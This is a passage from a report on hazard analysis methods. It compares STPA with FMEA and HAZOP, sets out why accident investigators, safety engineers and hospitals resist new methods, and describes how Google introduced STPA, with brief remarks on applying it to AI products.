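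In 2026 Leveson added a comparison with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method common in chemical plants in which a team considers how conditions such as flow or pressure could depart from the design. Before a fertiliser plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP on its carbon dioxide removal system and recommended 436 actions. The team did not notice that a gas supply valve needed to close when another unit shut down, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire identified its causes with less than half as many people and less than half as much time as the HAZOP team, though Leveson gives no hours.

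The blood gas analyser and the fertiliser plant were unfair tests of the older methods because researchers chose systems whose original analysis had already missed a serious problem. A fair set of cases would include some in which STPA had missed something and FMEA or HAZOP had a chance to find it. Leveson's chapter also does not state whether the person who analysed the blood gas analyser knew why it had been recalled. EPRI's trial is stronger evidence because experts applied all the methods to the same design, but its result depends on a single accident.

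Sulaman and colleagues noted that STPA's developers had produced many of the comparisons that favoured it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also published an STPA-based approach to software safety with Leveson in 2015. People who know a method well may apply it better than its ordinary users would, though these connections do not make the results wrong. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favoured STPA, over functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail.

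Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP. She points out that published studies often compare expert HAZOP teams with people new to STPA, and often use very simple systems, which would make STPA look worse than it is. She writes that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard methods, particularly once analysts have experience, but she calls for more research on cost.

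The older methods are no better validated. Shebl and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had formally examined whether FMEA results were valid. Neither of the two hospital teams they studied listed missed antibiotic doses as a failure, although staff reported these more often than any other failure. A company therefore cannot cite lack of proof as a reason to choose FMEA over STPA.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's trial

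The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants, many of which are replacing older controls with digital ones. It sponsored research into whether its staff could learn to review STPA analyses of these digital controls. Fifty-nine staff took part in 11 sessions (seminars, workshops and a discussion forum). In the exercises, they analysed real control systems whose flaws had led to incidents, without knowing what the flaws were. Every group found real flaws that the original teams, using traditional methods, had overlooked.

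In *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, Thomas (2021) concluded that staff could learn the basic concepts and that STPA would complement the agency's existing reviews. Teams of about four or more people produced the most consistent results. Attendance mattered more than professional background, and people who missed a session were confused in later ones. Thomas does not report how many hours the exercises took, but he notes that a full training course lasts 80 hours and that these sessions were not a substitute for one.

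The exercises do not show that STPA is better than other methods. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, the groups could consult an STPA expert, and no comparison group analysed the same systems with FMEA. Anyone who looked at the design again might have seen some of the flaws. All the systems had serious flaws, so the exercises could not show how often STPA raises false alarms about a sound design.

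The section of the report written by NRC staff is more cautious. They were most concerned about licence applications for systems without a backup of a different design, where the case for safety depends largely on a claim that STPA has found every significant hazard. They said the agency had no experience of such cases, no guidance for reviewing them and no criteria for judging whether the analysts were competent. They were also unsure what other evidence an applicant should provide. They recommended trying STPA on a real project with an expert's help. Their position supports using STPA to find additional problems, but not yet relying on it to show that a system is safe.

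### Why prevention is hard to measure

Nobody can observe an accident that a design change prevented. To estimate how many accidents hazard analysis prevents, researchers would have to compare similar systems, some analysed and some not, and count the accidents in each group. Serious accidents are rare, so the groups would have to be very large.

Suppose that each year one clinic in 100 has a patient who dies because nobody read an urgent message in time, and that hazard analysis would halve this rate. In a one-year study, we would expect about one death among 100 clinics without the analysis and half a death among 100 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow roughly 4,700 clinics in each group for a year. They would also have to assign the analysis at random,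 since clinics that volunteer may already be more careful.

Researchers count hazards instead because they can do so within weeks, but the counts depend on how finely analysts divide their findings. *An STPA Primer* shows this with a controller that opens train doors. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the train is moving, produce 16 combinations to check. The analyst can combine these into six table rows, because if the train is moving, the doors should stay closed whatever the other conditions are. If the analyst instead lists ten sensor readings, each with two values, there are 1,024 combinations, although the controller is no more dangerous. STPA's 175 scenarios for the blood gas analyser may therefore not represent more than twice as many problems as FMEA's 75.

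A long list also takes time to review. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that the number of entries can grow exponentially and calls this a major obstacle to completing an analysis. Some entries may describe hazards that existing safeguards already control. Others may describe serious hazards but prevent nothing because they lead to no change. The missile defence result is more persuasive than a count of entries because the people responsible for the system thought the findings justified a six-month delay.

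Even without a measured reduction in accidents, a company can work out how large the reduction would need to be to justify the cost of STPA. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 300 person-hours that the manufacturing company spent on its first STPA would cost $30,000. If an accident would cost $10 million, the analysis would pay for itself by reducing the probability of that accident by 0.3 percentage points, not counting the cost of any fixes. That reduction seems plausible for a system with many interacting controllers that nobody has analysed before, but much less plausible for a film recommendation service.

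### Evidence on machine-learning systems

There is less evidence on machine-learning systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes "surprisingly minimal empirical effort" to develop and test system-level hazard analysis for AI. The paper applied STPA and found potential sources of harm in both the development and operation of AI systems. This shows that the method is usable, but not that it is worth the cost.

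The text-to-image study by Rismani and colleagues gives the clearest figures on effort, which work out to about one entry per 40 to 45 minutes of analysis. But it is a weak comparison of the two methods, because the same researcher led both analyses at each stage and could have carried ideas from one into the other.

Mylius cites a pilot at Google as a sign that modest effort can produce useful results early, but that pilot concerned the reliability of online services, not the behaviour of a machine-learning model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that earlier research found STPA potentially useful but too slow for rapid development.

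Teams at an AI company usually have to decide whether to spend a week on hazard analysis, using STPA or FMEA, or on more red-teaming and model evaluations. Researchers have instead compared STPA with FMEA, a choice these teams seldom face. A company could test the alternatives by giving two similar teams the same unreleased product and the same number of hours, one for STPA and the other for red-teaming. Outside experts could then rate the combined findings without knowing which team produced each one, and the company could record which findings led to changes and which problems users later reported. One trial would take only a few person-weeks, but the company would need to repeat it on several products to separate the effect of the method from the skill of the teams.

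## Why practitioners in older industries also resist new safety methods

AI practitioners often find new safety methods slow, unfamiliar and poorly proven. Accident investigators, safety engineers and hospital staff have raised many of the same objections, although most of them work where a safety analysis is expected. Their experience helps to separate obstacles that almost any organisation would face from those that come from how AI companies work.

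### Why accident investigators keep their old methods

Accident analysis methods based on systems theory, such as STAMP, trace the causes of an accident to the relationships between people, equipment and organisations. Researchers have promoted these methods for years, but few practitioners use them. Underwood (2013) set out to explain why in a doctoral thesis, *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*.

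Underwood interviewed 42 people in ten countries: 17 health and safety professionals, ten specialists in human factors (how people interact with equipment and procedures), nine full-time accident investigators and six researchers. Between them they had worked in 25 industries, including rail, aviation, health care and nuclear power. Most of the practitioners did not know STAMP or the two other leading methods of its kind. About half of them relied on colleagues to keep up to date, and only 23 per cent used research literature.

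The interviewees most often raised these themes:

| Theme | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| The need to assign accountability affects the analysis | 45% |
| Methods are not designed for practitioners | 43% |
| A method needs empirical validation | 38% |
| The analyst picks a technique to suit the situation | 36% |
| Earlier training and experience affect the analysis | 36% |
| A method has to suit the analyst's way of thinking | 31% |
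| Analysis takes time | 26% |
| Company policy affects the analysis | 26% |
| Research is too conceptual | 26% |
| The amount of training matters | 24% |
| Earlier training and experience affect which method the analyst prefers | 24% |

Systems-based methods discourage blame, but many investigations have to establish who was responsible. One specialist described an analysis whose main purpose was to judge whether a prosecution would succeed. An investigator pointed out that managers who investigate accidents in their own organisation avoid examining their own management chain. An analyst using STAMP would include that chain in the control structure. This obstacle should be weaker for STPA, because hazard analysis takes place before an accident, but managers may still dislike a diagram that shows their decisions as possible causes of harm.

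Interviewees wanted proof that a method had worked in industry, and consultants needed a track record to convince clients. But when Underwood asked what features they wanted in a method, usability made up 54 per cent of the answers and validity only 27 per cent. One health and safety professional said validity came "very much down the line", after speed and whether other people understood the technique. Better evidence alone would therefore probably not persuade practitioners to adopt a method they found hard to use.

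Some investigators had little choice of method. A researcher who taught investigators said those in training wanted to learn about every model, but often went back to employers who had already chosen one. Others lacked the money or access for a wider analysis. One investigator said his agency skipped about 14 in 15 of the field investigations it should have done because it lacked funding. Investigators may also be unable to interview senior managers or see a supplier's confidential documents.

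Underwood recruited whoever was available, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the obstacles for the whole profession. The answers also varied widely between groups. Eight of the ten human factors specialists said the methods were not designed for practitioners, compared with about a quarter of the health and safety professionals. The study was about accident analysis, so its findings apply to STPA only by analogy.

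Keeping an old method can also be reasonable. Underwood and a colleague analysed a British train derailment with STAMP and two other methods. One was based on the popular Swiss cheese model, in which accidents happen when holes in several layers of protection line up. Like STAMP, this method captured the wider system, but it took about half as long. Underwood concluded that the gap between research and practice may matter less than advocates of the newer methods suggest, provided that practitioners apply the older model properly.

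### Six investigators try STAMP

Underwood also tested STAMP on six people from the aviation industry who were taking an accident investigation course at Cranfield University. One had more than 20 years' experience of analysing accidents, but four had three years or less. The course had staged a railway accident in which a train killed a track engineer, and the participants had examined the site and interviewed witnesses. After a lesson on STAMP, they applied it to their evidence in a two-hour workshop, with Underwood there to help. They then rated their agreement with a series of statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

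On average they agreed that STAMP dealt well with organisational causes and with the relationships between parts of a system (both 5.0), and slightly agreed that it was a suitable way to analyse accidents (4.0). They did not find it easy to understand (2.3) or use (2.5), and most felt they had not had enough training. All six had trouble defining the hazards, and only three completed the last step.

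Four of the six joined a discussion afterwards. One thought he might use the control structure diagram in future, while two said they would not use STAMP. Their reasons included employers who required another method, the effort involved, and reluctance to try something new during a real investigation.

Some of these reactions came from the exercise. The participants complained that STAMP had no timeline of events, but the full procedure includes one. Underwood had told them to skip it because they had already made timelines. When he reminded them, they still wanted the timeline in the main diagram. Their praise for STAMP's treatment of organisational causes is also weak evidence, because they had gathered very little information about the organisations involved.

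Underwood concluded that STAMP would struggle to gain acceptance unless it became easier to use and produced clearer diagrams. The six participants' first two hours with the method can show that it is hard to start using, but not whether it is worth learning. The students in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment found STPA about as easy as the older methods after two hours of training, possibly because they had fewer habits to unlearn.

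### Safety engineers' views of their own work

For *System Safety Practice* (2018), Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed 124 people who work on the safety of engineered systems, most often in aerospace and carmaking. Ninety knew FMEA or a closely related method, but only 16 mentioned a method based on STAMP.

Respondents said that safety decisions depended mainly on expert opinion and experience from earlier projects. They typically rated schedule pressure and postponed safety decisions as having a high negative impact on their work. About a third said that economic factors often strongly influenced how hazards were handled, and about half said this happened rarely or occasionally.

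Many of the respondents' complaints resemble those of ethicists and social scientists at AI companies. Thirty respondents said that their role was not clearly defined, while 56 said that it was. Some of the 30 lacked authority or had to rush through checklists after others had made the decisions. One felt like "a late check in the box". Two people said that having a clear role led other engineers to push all responsibility for safety on to them. In written comments, 24 respondents described an unsupportive safety culture and 20 a supportive one.

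Gleirscher and Nyokabi also asked whether existing standards and methods were adequate for seven kinds of system. The typical answer was "adequate" for air traffic control and medical systems, but "not adequate" for applications of AI and machine learning, which received the lowest rating of the seven. Safety engineers therefore share AI developers' doubts about technical fit, so these doubts are not just an excuse to avoid safety work. However, the question covered both standards and methods, and respondents may have been thinking mainly of missing standards. They answered in 2017, before today's general-purpose models existed. They were also volunteers recruited online, so they may not represent their profession.

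### Why complaints about FMEA keep returning

Engineers also still find FMEA difficult after long use. Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues (2024), in *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model*, found that engineers have made much the same criticisms since at least 1991. That year an engineer named McKinney published a review of FMEAs from nine suppliers that listed seven deficiencies, including careless severity ratings, missing data sources, a narrow scope and late delivery. Every supplier's work had some of these deficiencies, and at least one supplier's had all seven. The suppliers' contracts required them to follow the US military standard, which already contained instructions on each point.

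Two later reviews, in 2009 and 2013, independently reached similar conclusions. In 2017 another group collected criticisms of FMEA from 220 papers and 109 patents. The most common criticisms were about the difficulty of applying the method, including its cost, the time it takes, its subjectivity and its late use.

Perreault and colleagues think many of these complaints arise because standards recommend doing an FMEA early, while the design can still change, but much of the information for the worksheet arrives later. Engineers often start from users' needs, divide the design into smaller and smaller parts, and then build and test those parts in the reverse order. The team can therefore describe a failure's effect on users at the start, but it needs a detailed design to identify physical causes and prototype tests to score the remedies. A team that begins the FMEA early has to guess at this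 missing information, but changes become expensive if it waits.

Perreault and colleagues based this explanation on comparing the worksheet with a standard development process, and did not observe any teams at work. But it fits the Department of Defense's 1980 complaint that analyses came too late to improve designs. It also suggests that short release cycles worsened a timing problem that already existed before software companies faced it. Perreault and colleagues would keep FMEA but concentrate it on the new and risky parts of a design, because listing every failure mode of even a moderately complex product is often impossible.

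### Hospital staff as newcomers to FMEA

Hospital staff resemble AI practitioners more closely than safety engineers do, because they are highly trained but seldom trained in hazard analysis. A patient safety programme introduced FMEA to 24 British hospitals between 2004 and 2008, according to Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz*. For *Failure mode and effects analysis*, a study of hospital staff's views, researchers interviewed 20 pharmacists and a nurse who led work on medicines in hospitals taking part in a national improvement programme. The interviewees considered FMEA structured but subjective. One warned that the scores could "change dramatically" if a team's members changed halfway through.

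Shebl and colleagues invited 70 staff to join the two FMEAs on antibiotics, but only 14 did. The researchers later asked the other 56 to comment on the results. After three weeks of reminders, they had three replies, all from senior doctors. One doctor pointed out failures that the teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies, so the low turnout probably made the analysis worse.

The time FMEA takes helps to explain the reluctance. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises hospitals to allow 10 to 15 hours of team meetings for a first FMEA on a narrow topic, and to hold them away from the wards.

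*Failure mode and effects analysis* describes a small American radiotherapy clinic's first attempt at FMEA. The facilitator began by presenting real radiotherapy accidents to the staff, who agreed that the work was worth their time. Eight people, a large part of the clinical staff, then mapped one type of treatment in 183 small steps. They successfully split up the mapping, but when they tried to split up the FMEA the same way, they lacked the time and confidence to do it without the facilitator. Weekly drop-in sessions with the facilitator solved the problem. About three people came to each session and analysed roughly ten failure modes an hour.

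The team found 409 failure modes and classed 106 as high risk. The highest score, 648, went to patients leaving without a follow-up appointment because the front desk was too busy. Staff added the appointment to the discharge instructions and, when they had time, walked the patient to the desk. The team then lowered the score to 72, based on its own estimate rather than a count of missed appointments.

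Different professions can also judge the same safeguards differently. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and radiation therapists gave significantly different detection scores for 44 per cent of the failure modes. The researchers suggest that the physicists, who had designed many of the department's checks, knew better what those checks could catch.

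These hospitals show that newcomers can complete an FMEA if they have a trained facilitator and protected time. The published accounts may be too encouraging, though, because teams that abandon the analysis have little reason to publish.

### How regulators can entrench an old method

Regulation can bring a method into general use, as the US chemical safety rule did in 1992, but it can also make that method hard to replace. A human factors specialist told Underwood that nuclear regulators "dictate exactly what methods need to be used" and are slow to change their opinions.

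Once a regulator accepts analyses in a particular form, its reviewers learn to judge that form and companies train their staff to produce it. A company that submits something unfamiliar risks a delay while reviewers work out how to assess it, a problem the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff foresaw with STPA. A health and safety professional gave another reason companies resist change, saying of a licensed nuclear plant that "you don't ever want to change it" because the owner has already spent so much money.

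Official records can have the same effect, because many accident databases sort causes into categories taken from older theories. One of Underwood's interviewees had to convert systems-based findings into these categories, which can remove the details the newer method was meant to reveal.

Perreault and colleagues argue that government and industry standards are part of the reason FMEA has not changed. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, refers to FMEA in its guidance on making medical devices easier to use safely. A stable method has advantages, since reviewers know its weaknesses and engineers can use their training at a new employer. Regulators can also require an analysis without specifying the method, as the chemical safety rule does. A maritime investigator told Underwood that the international rules also left him some flexibility.

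### When safety work becomes paperwork

Researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work safer. Clutter takes time away from useful precautions, and it can make staff cynical enough to comply only superficially.

*Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (Australian Institute of Health and Safety, 2026) describes research that found two forms of safety clutter in construction companies. Some practices rested on false assumptions, such as the belief that a company's total injury rate reliably indicates the risk of a serious injury. Others had outlived their purpose. One safety coordinator described a policy that "does not match what we actually do now". Companies found it easy to add requirements after an accident but difficult to remove them, and they often applied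 the new requirements to work that did not carry the same risk.

Hazard analysis can add to the clutter. At the radiotherapy clinic, the remedy for five of the ten highest-scoring failures was to add or reword a checklist item. Another of the ten failures was that staff might not complete a checklist. Each new item may be sensible, but a longer checklist has more items that busy staff might skip.

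A hazard analysis can become mere paperwork. McKinney's nine suppliers all delivered the FMEAs their contracts required, but all the FMEAs were deficient. A respondent to Gleirscher and Nyokabi criticised the "transfer of concern from assessment to compliance", in which people stop asking whether a system is safe and ask only whether they have met the standard.

Practitioners who resist another safety method may be protecting time for work that reduces danger. A company can check whether its analyses are useful by recording what each one changed, such as a design, a staffing level or a decision to release. An analysis of a sound design may rightly change nothing, but if a long series of analyses changes nothing, they are probably only paperwork.

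### Which obstacles are peculiar to AI companies

The studies of older industries and of AI companies asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable, though the kinds of obstacle they found are.

| Obstacle | Older industries | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Common | Common |
| Methods that are hard to learn or use | Common | Common |
| Doubt that a new method works | Common | Common |
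| Fear of blame or legal liability | Common | Reported |
| Safety staff with little influence | Mixed | Common |
| Few people trained in hazard analysis | Common in hospitals | Common |
| Rules or policies that favour an older method | Common | Rare |
| Freedom to skip hazard analysis | Depends on the industry | Usual |
| A product with uses its maker cannot foresee | Rare | Common for general-purpose models |

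Most of the obstacles that AI practitioners describe therefore also occur in older industries. The lack of expertise affected hospitals too, and the radiotherapy clinic partly overcame it by sending one person on a five-day course. The technical difficulties arise wherever machine learning is used, so a carmaker that builds a self-driving system will also face many of them.

The last two rows of the table show what is more distinctive about AI companies. The same reluctance is more serious there because they are free to skip hazard analysis. An investigator who rejects STAMP still has to explain the accident another way, and an aircraft manufacturer that rejects STPA must still give the regulator a safety analysis. A team at an AI company that rejects both STPA and FMEA may never search the whole system for hazards. But the team also has no established method to replace and no licensed design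 to reopen, so if its managers wanted a new method, it could adopt one faster than a nuclear plant could.

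## What happened when Google introduced STPA

Google's experience is the best-documented test of whether a software company will adopt STPA by choice. No regulator required it, and Google's engineers had no formal hazard analysis method to give up. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) reports that Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep its online services running, first used STPA in 2020. Most of the cases it describes are software outages rather than harms from machine-learning models, but the SREs met many of the obstacles that AI practitioners report.

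The engineers already had reasons to look for a new method. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, explains that error budgets suited simple web services, but that even one privacy breach or loss of data is unacceptable. Diagrams of how data moves between programs could have more than 100 nodes and were almost always incomplete or out of date. Reviews of past outages could not reveal a kind of failure that had never happened.

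The effort also had senior support. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Snover recalls that Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering, challenged him to find a way to balance reliability and innovation without accepting such losses. Snover joined Google from Microsoft partly to work on STPA.

### The pilot

Mylius quotes the result of an STPA pilot that Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas of MIT described in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If each engineer worked half-time, the pilot took about five engineer-months, which is little effort for a company whose outages can affect billions of people.

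The benefit is less certain than the cost. The incidents had already happened, and a defect is easier to match to an outage when the cause is known. No one can check whether managers would have fixed the defects in time. Thomas also has a stake in the method because he helped to develop it. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) lists Google among the organisations he has worked with.

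### How a quota reduction caused an outage

Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain the method using a 2021 outage. Google sets a quota of computing resources for some of its internal software. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors how much each service uses and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In STPA terms, the rightsizer is the controller, the reduction is its control action, and the usage figures are its feedback.

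The analysts first asked when a reduction would be unsafe. One answer was that the rightsizer might reduce a quota below what the service needs, which would starve the service of resources. This unsafe control action gave them a safety requirement: the rightsizer must never do that. They then considered four kinds of scenario in which it could happen anyway:

- The rightsizer itself behaves incorrectly.
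- The rightsizer receives wrong usage figures, or none.
- The rightsizer sends a command that the quota system never receives.
- The quota system behaves incorrectly.

The second possibility stood out. Several data collectors supplied the usage figures, and the calculation that combined them was complicated. If the result was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed but shrink the quota too far. Engineers had focused heavily on the algorithm that adjusted quotas but understood the usage figures it relied on less well.

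In the 2021 outage, the rightsizer received incorrect figures about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what appears to be the same event and gives the delay as 30 days. He adds that no engineer was monitoring the signs of the coming change.

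Uber's one-second pause before braking had the same weakness, because a delay protects people only if someone is paying attention. The rightsizer case also shows why STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system. The outage began suddenly, but the system had been in a hazardous state for weeks, long enough to correct the quota. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the remedies included redesigning parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer.

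The case illustrates STPA clearly but is weaker evidence that the method was necessary. An FMEA of the data collectors could have listed "usage figure too low" as a failure mode and traced its effects. Falzone and Treynor Sloss also do not make clear whether the engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage. If it was after, the engineers already knew which scenario to look for.

### A flaw found before anyone wrote the code

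A second case avoids the problem of hindsight because the system was still being planned. Klein, an SRE who works on Google Maps, analysed a design for copying road closures from an outside supplier's list onto the map. Whenever a new list arrived, the software would compare it with the previous one and send only the differences to Google Maps. Everyone who had looked at the design approved of it. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA.

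They found that the system could permanently miss a closure. Suppose a new list of closures adds 25th Street, but the request to update the map fails. The next list also contains 25th Street, so the software finds no difference and never retries the update. Google Maps then keeps directing drivers into a closed street. The design depended on the previous list always matching the map. In the revised design, the software also receives feedback about which closures are on the map.

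Klein and colleagues describe this as a case in which no component failed. That slightly overstates STPA's advantage, because the sequence starts with a failed request, which an FMEA could also have included. But a team using FMEA would still have had to notice that the next comparison would hide the failure.

The first session revealed three gaps, and the developers asked for another session. Five engineers spent a total of about 27 hours and found seven design flaws after examining roughly a fifth of the control structure. That is about four hours per flaw, including the time to fix it, which only meant rewriting the design document. This is the strongest of Google's published figures on the time STPA takes, because the work took place before launch and led to specific changes.

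The savings are harder to verify. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, slides from a later workshop, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) give the time as 26 hours and say that finding the flaws in testing or after launch would have taken weeks or months. They also claim that the analysis prevented a major outage for every user in a region. The flaw was real, but the size of the outage it could have caused is an estimate.

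### Doing a fifth of the analysis

Klein says in the podcast that Google's engineers usually complete only about 20 per cent of an STPA, because by then they have found so much that they have no time for the rest. They also rank their findings by how many ways a loss scenario could occur and, more importantly, by how much it would cost to prevent. Snover contrasts this with the approach taught at MIT, which he considers suited to nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to solve every problem.

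This makes STPA practical for a team with a launch date, but it weakens any claim of complete coverage. A team that stops after finding seven flaws in a fifth of the control structure has good reason to suspect more in the rest. Ranking by the cost of prevention could also leave a severe problem until last because it is expensive to prevent. That may be a sensible compromise for a map, but the team would need to rank by severity first for the clinic's urgent messages.

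Talking with teams was useful even before the formal steps began. Snover says that when facilitators asked teams what their system was for, they were often met with silence. The most common problem the facilitators found was broken feedback, followed by unclear goals. Snover also says that STPA takes some getting used to, and Klein describes himself as a former "STPA hater".

### Why trainees did not go on to use the method

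Google's formal STPA training began in 2021 with a class of 40. Holthaus, a technical writer who develops the courses, reports that the instructors at first used existing materials, including the story of the Mars Polar Lander crash. Software engineers found the stories interesting but could not see how they applied to "my pure software system".

The lander crashed because of a gap in its software requirements, so the example was more relevant than the engineers thought. They struggled to recognise their own work in it, which is a different problem from a poor technical fit. A company that builds language models might get the same reaction if it taught STPA with examples from Google Maps.

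The instructors next tried a two-day class on control structures alone. Its seven participants each modelled a different software system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about all seven to give useful advice. Participants made a solid start, but two days did not give them enough time to learn how much detail to include. The class was also less compelling without the later steps, in which the control structure helps to reveal design flaws.

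Choosing the level of detail for a control structure is difficult because software engineers are used to diagrams that show every movement of data. Holthaus's example of such a diagram has 33 boxes, and he calls it simple by Google's standards. A typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. One had only four, and the analysts noticed immediately that a controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

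Google then built one-hour courses on each step of STPA. Each course introduced the step with an example from outside Google, followed by one from a real Google system. Participants praised the Google examples, and the instructors learned which arguments persuaded engineers. One was that designers think carefully about commands but spend little time on feedback. Another was that STPA narrows a search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred.

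A three-day workshop on the whole method came next. Registration filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Holthaus thinks the others probably could not spare three days. Attendees enjoyed the workshop and said they were still interested in STPA, but most did not try it on their own systems.

Google's trainers had therefore solved the problem of relevance, but most trainees still did not use the method. Holthaus does not report why the trainees stopped. They may have lacked confidence, or their managers may not have given them time. Better lessons would help with a lack of confidence but not with a lack of time.

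Google responded by asking for less time at the start. It created 30- and 60-minute tutorials based on Google examples and advertised the workshop at the end of each. People who signed up after a tutorial would probably be more motivated to attend. Google also began building a self-paced version of the workshop, with short recordings, homework and templates. Trainees would start analysing their own system as they watched, and an STPA expert would join them later. Holthaus describes this as a plan and gives no figures on whether more people completed an analysis.

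Thomas and Young also recommend linking training to practice. In their model of a successful project, a company provides two to five days of training, then invites trainees to join a first analysis with an experienced facilitator. The facilitator assigns work and reviews it regularly, so trainees don't have to start alone.

### Census data and training materials

One Google incident resembles a common problem in machine learning. Google Maps imported a US Census dataset with correct city names for 44 states and wrong ones for six. The dataset passed its evaluation, and Google learned of the errors from users after publication.

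Barroso (2025), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, compares two investigations of the incident. The first was a conventional root cause analysis. It blamed inadequate evaluation tools and a sample of states that had missed the errors. The second used CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the counterpart of STPA for investigating incidents that have already happened. It examined what each group had believed:

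- Programme managers thought the data had been produced in the same way for every state. They did not know that the tool's default checks did not suit this type of data.
- The evaluators thought the data was sound because no check looked for wrong city names.
- The engineers expected that reversing the import would be slow and that programme managers would quickly make manual corrections. The two sets of fixes then conflicted.

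The root cause analysis had noted the conflicting fixes, but its improvement plan covered only tools and evaluation, whereas the CAST plan also covered incident response. Barroso concludes that CAST gave much better lessons and recommendations, but this is the judgement of an engineer who uses the method, and the two analyses overlapped.

A machine-learning model can pass a test for the same reason this dataset did. If few of the clinic's test messages came from older patients, the model could score well and still miss those patients' emergencies. An analysis of beliefs and feedback would prompt someone to ask who chose the test messages and what that person assumed about them. But the CAST analysis came after the incident, so this case does not show that STPA would have found the problem beforehand.

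Google has also used STPA on a programme related to AI, though the analysis did not examine an AI model. Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, analysed a programme that selects training materials about generative AI for Google's divisions. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, about 50 hours in total. MIT's *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule* (2025) gives the total as 45 hours.

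The control structure had company leaders at the top, above the team that selected the materials and the representatives who promoted learning in each division. The analysis found that divisions took part unevenly and that their representatives lacked support. The representatives had too much content, sometimes moved to other work, and did not know whether the training had any effect. Ram and Holthaus proposed better progress reports to leaders, stronger support from those leaders, and better feedback about the materials and their impact.

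They acknowledge that the analysis was not exhaustive. They list faster onboarding and more support from executives among the results but give no measurements. An experienced manager might have reached similar conclusions without STPA. The case is still relevant to AI companies because it shows that three people can use STPA to examine responsibilities within an organisation. Carlucci and colleagues found many of the gaps in AI developers' published policies in this area.

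### What carries over to machine learning

The rightsizer analysis would be much the same if a trained model chose the quotas. Analysts would still ask what information the model receives, when its decisions would be dangerous, and who would notice a bad one. Many AI products also contain ordinary software, closely resembling what Google analysed, for collecting data, installing new versions and sending alerts.

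One of Google's most persuasive arguments for STPA does not apply to machine learning. Holthaus tells engineers that they can use loss scenarios to find the lines of code that could cause an outage. If the faulty decision comes from a trained model, there are no such lines to correct.

Google also learns of outages quickly and can redesign most of the software involved, because it controls that software. A company that sells a model to a clinic cannot change parts of the system such as the nurses' schedule.

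In a closer example from the US Air Force, Thomas and Young report that applying STPA took about one to two weeks before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. The test had a defined task and was run by an organisation accustomed to safety reviews, so it too differs from the release of a general-purpose model.

### The workshops of 2026

Google's engineers taught two public workshops in March 2026. At MIT, Thomas and colleagues gave participants sentences with blanks for the controller, the command and the circumstances. In the exercise, participants had to work out why an engineer does not roll back a faulty new version of a service to the previous one.

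Some of the suggested answers were technical. For example, a safety check might block the rollback because another engineer had already made an emergency repair by hand, which the system is designed not to overwrite. Another was that the organisation's culture favours fast development over rolling back. An STPA can therefore record commercial pressure as a cause of harm alongside technical faults such as a broken alert.

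The next day, Klein, Barroso and Holthaus offered *STPA for Software Workshop* (2026), a half-day session at a conference for SREs, with small-group exercises on a real Google system. The previous October, they had warned a conference audience that they would not teach the method in 90 minutes. The short sessions therefore introduce STPA and encourage people to learn it, and the templates help beginners to start. Neither has yet been shown to increase the number of completed analyses.

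Thomas and colleagues also report in the MIT slides that analysts using STPA several times identified critical flaws weeks before those flaws led to a major outage. This is better evidence of the method's accuracy than the pilot, because the analysts identified the flaws before the outages happened. However, the slides do not explain why nobody fixed the flaws in time, which is what a company deciding whether to pay for an analysis most needs to know.

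### A company reporting on itself

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Google employees who teach or promote STPA, and some of it reads like advertising. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, told prospective attendees that the method could help them "become a 1000x engineer". Falzone and Treynor Sloss report hundreds of scenarios from analyses that each took only weeks of engineer time, but not how many scenarios were false alarms, how many analyses found nothing useful, or whether outages became rarer. Holthaus's account of the training is more credible because it includes failures that Google could have kept private.

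A failed project elsewhere suggests that other organisations may not get the same results. Thomas and Young audited a government-funded STPA of an important information system. The analysis had run for several years without producing the expected results. They checked it against an industry standard for STPA and gave it zero on 57 of 70 items. The engineers were talented, but they had no experienced facilitator, no formal training in STPA and no plan for carrying it out.

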